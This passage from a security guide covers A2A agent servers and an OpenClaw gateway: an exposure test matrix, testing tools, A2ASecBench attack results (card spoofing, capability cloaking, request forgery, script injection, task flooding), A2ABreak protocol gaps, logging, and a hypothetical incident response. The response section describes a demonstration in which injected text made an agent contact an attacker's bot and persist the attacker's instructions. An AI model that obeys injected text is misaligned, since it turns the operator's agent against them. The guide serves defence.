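| Repeat with a peer's valid token | It adds access to `/a2a` and nothing else | Two routes share a list of credentials, or one has no check of its own. |
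| Call an operator method at `/a2a` with the peer's token | Error -32601, unknown method | A permission error means that the method exists there behind a single check. Success is an incident. |
| From the laptop, open the console's WebSocket with a foreign `Origin` and a valid operator token | Refusal | Any web page that an employee visits may be able to talk to the console. |

The expired token should be a genuine one that expired several minutes earlier. An invented string would fail the signature check, so it wouldn't test whether expired tokens are rejected. The operator method should be read-only, such as one that returns the agent's status, so that nothing changes if the call unexpectedly succeeds. The team should also repeat the origin test while claiming to be a command-line client, and again through any proxy, because OpenClaw's earlier origin checks missed both cases.

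The forwarder's list contains 21 network routes if each of A2A's 11 methods is listed separately and the plugins count as one. Trying each route with four kinds of credential takes 84 requests from each position, few enough for a script to send after every release, new plugin or firewall change.

### Tools for A2A and OpenClaw

Most A2A tools test whether two agents will understand each other, not whether they are exposed to attack. According to *Announcing the A2A Inspector*, the Inspector performs "basic validation" of the card and messages, and offers a live chat and a view of the raw requests. Google Cloud claims in its deployment guide that the tool ensures an agent "fully complies" with the specification, but checking one card and a few messages can't establish that. The raw view is still useful for seeing what a refusal contains.

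a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), the integration testing kit, verifies that different A2A libraries and versions work together. A third tool, the A2A TCK, is the official compliance suite and runs against a live server, as actioncard explains in the documentation of an A2A library for the Elixir language. UltraSkye, in *a2a-compliance*, offers a separate checker with probes for SSRF, encryption, cross-origin access and authentication, and lists no security probes in the official suite. That comparison comes from the author of the rival tool, but it matches the suite's stated purpose.

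The `openclaw security audit` command checks the gateway's settings from the inside. It can't replace the outside scan, because the path from the internet also depends on routers, cloud firewalls and proxies that other people configure. The `--fix` option changes settings, so the operator should first run the command without it and read the findings.

### The A2ASecBench benchmark

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of attacks specific to A2A. The researchers adapted the A2A project's official sample system to travel, healthcare and finance. In each version, a host agent passed a user's requests to three remote agents, and all four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model turned each attack into test cases for the three settings. The researchers then repeated four of the attacks with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's filtering software, in front of the host.

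| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | Registers near-copies of a genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Hides functions behind a harmless card | 100% | Not tested |
| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass subtasks round in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
| Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks and withholds the input they wait for | 100% | 85–91% |
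| Agent-side request forgery | Sends a file link that leads to an internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document that contains a script | 100% | 91–94% |

The rates depend heavily on how Li and colleagues defined success. In the spoofing test, a model had to pick the genuine card from 11, so a random choice would fail 91% of the time. A failure rate of 82% is barely better than chance, which suggests that the text of a card does little to help a model identify the genuine one. The spoofing figures are averages over several models, and Grok 4 did best.

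Capability cloaking counted as successful whenever the system failed to detect the hidden functions, and the sample system apparently had no way to detect them. The more informative result is that a single cloaked agent lowered the system's score on ordinary healthcare tasks from 0.872 to 0.595. Script injection counted as successful if the marked document reached the client, whether or not a browser ran the script.

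Demonstration code usually lacks the quotas and address checks that a production system needs, so the 100% figures don't measure deployed agents. The results with the filter are more informative. The filter worked best against links to internal addresses, which are easy to recognise in text, and did little against floods of individually harmless tasks.

A model can ignore its system prompt, so the forwarder should still rely on the address check in its file fetcher, even though Li and colleagues call a stricter prompt for the host a critical defence. Their other proposal, a quota on half-open tasks for each caller, is sounder. The forwarder can test its own limit of 50 unfinished tasks by leaving 50 quotations waiting for input and requesting one more. The server should refuse the extra request, and another partner should notice no delay.

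### Why a conforming agent can still be insecure

A conformance suite compares behaviour with the specification, so it can't detect when the specification fails to require a necessary protection. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in A2A 1.0. They used language models to help turn the specification into 929 structured statements, from which they built a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched that model for attacks that are possible even when every party follows the rules and enables every optional safeguard.

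The search produced 16 candidates. Manual review confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. The confirmed gaps include these:

- A conversation's context has no owner, so another client who learns its identifier can join it.
- An update stream can continue after the client has lost permission to see the task.
- A task can wait for input forever, because no rule sets a time limit.
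- Agents can delegate to each other in a circle until none of them can proceed.

Lotfi and colleagues checked three of their findings with formal models but didn't attack running servers. A careful developer can close most of these gaps without breaking the protocol, for instance by recording who owns each context. A server would pass a conformance test with or without this safeguard, so the team should treat a pass as evidence that partners can connect, and run its own tests with two accounts to find out whether partners can read each other's work.

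### Logging requests that look successful

JSON-RPC can make an attack invisible in an ordinary web log. Suppose the manufacturer's rival tries 500 task identifiers. The server correctly refuses each one, but it may put the refusal inside a successful HTTP response. The access log then contains 500 lines like this:

```text
10:42:07 203.0.113.9 POST /a2a 200
```

An alarm that watches for HTTP errors would stay silent. The application has to write its own record after it has parsed the body and checked the caller:

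```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:42:07Z",
  "request": "r-90412",
  "caller": "rival-purchasing",
  "method": "GetTask",
  "task": "t-7",
  "http_status": 200,
  "rpc_error": -32001,
  "reason": "wrong_owner"
}
```

The server should assign the request number, because two callers may choose the same JSON-RPC `id`. A stream needs a second record when it ends, since it can begin with status 200 and fail ten minutes later.

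The same request number should appear beside every model call, tool call and outgoing request that follows. Otherwise, an investigator may see that a partner sent a message and that a file left the server, but not whether the message caused the transfer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the lack of this kind of tracing as an obstacle to investigation after an attack. Traces contain customers' text, so the team should delete them on a schedule and restrict who can read them.

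Records should be sent immediately to another machine where the agent's account can add entries but not change them, because an intruder with operator access can often delete local files. Useful triggers for alarms include repeated `wrong_owner` results, a partner calling unknown methods, a newly paired device and any change to the configuration.

### Responding to an exposed console

Suppose the forwarder runs its employees' gateway on OpenClaw. On Friday 2 October at 14:10, a contractor rebuilds the container and publishes port 18789 on every address. The weekly outside scan finds the port at 09:00 on Tuesday 6 October, by which time it has been exposed for 90 hours and 50 minutes.

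At 09:05, an employee blocks the port at the hosting provider's firewall, over both IPv4 and IPv6, and repeats the scan to confirm that the port is closed. New firewall rules can leave existing connections open, so the employee also moves the machine to an isolated network with no outgoing traffic. The employee leaves the machine on because shutting it down would erase the list of running programs and connections. The quoting agent runs elsewhere, but the team pauses it until somebody has compared the margins with last week's.

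From 09:15 to 09:45, the team copies the machine's memory and disk, the gateway and proxy logs, and the provider's network records. It also saves the lists of paired devices and scheduled jobs. The team must do this before any upgrade or automatic repair, which would overwrite evidence.

The logs then show whether the exposure led to a break-in. Most visitors only loaded the sign-in page. But at 03:12 on Sunday, a client at an unknown address used the correct token on an HTTP route to start an agent run, and a minute later an unfamiliar device appeared in the list of paired devices. The token had leaked, and its holder had full operator rights.

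At 10:00, two employees start replacing credentials from computers that never connected to the gateway. They begin with the gateway's token and the carriers' passwords, then continue with the model provider's key, the database account, the messaging tokens and the webhook secrets. With 14 credentials at about five minutes each, they finish at 10:35. Three rules matter here:

- The employees revoke each old credential where it was issued. Deleting it in the console isn't enough, because ClawDocs relays a finding by OX Security that OpenClaw kept backup copies of credentials after their removal.
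- They end sessions that began with the old credentials, since some services keep these alive after a password change.
- They keep the new credentials off the suspect machine, where an intruder's program could read them.

The list has to include secrets that the agent merely saw, such as a password that someone pasted into a conversation.

At 10:35, the team revokes every paired device, including the employees' own, because device tokens are separate from the gateway's token. It then compares the saved copy of the machine with Thursday's backup, looking for changes to tool permissions, approval settings, allowed origins, trusted proxies, plugins and scheduled jobs.

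The agent's instructions and long-term memory need the same comparison. ClawDocs describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which injected text made an OpenClaw agent connect to an attacker's Telegram bot and add the attacker's instructions to its identity file. A scheduled task in Windows then restored those instructions every two minutes, so they would have returned if an operator had cleaned only the identity file.

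At noon, the team decides to rebuild the machine because a stranger started an agent run with operator rights and could have changed anything the agent's account could reach. The team could have kept the machine if authentication had been on throughout, the version had no known authentication bypass, and complete logs from another machine showed no unknown sign-in. If the logs had been missing, the team should still have rebuilt.

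The team installs the current release on a new machine and restores business data from Thursday's backup. Employees re-enter changes made since that backup by hand. The team does not copy the old device list or any memory written since Friday afternoon. At 15:00, the team repeats the full test from outside and from a laptop. At 15:30, it reconnects the console and resumes quotations.

The forwarder should tell the carriers about the break-in when their passwords change, so they can check their own logs for misuse. If the intruder could have read personal data, EU law generally gives the forwarder 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority. The team learned of the Sunday sign-in on Tuesday morning, so it has until Friday morning.
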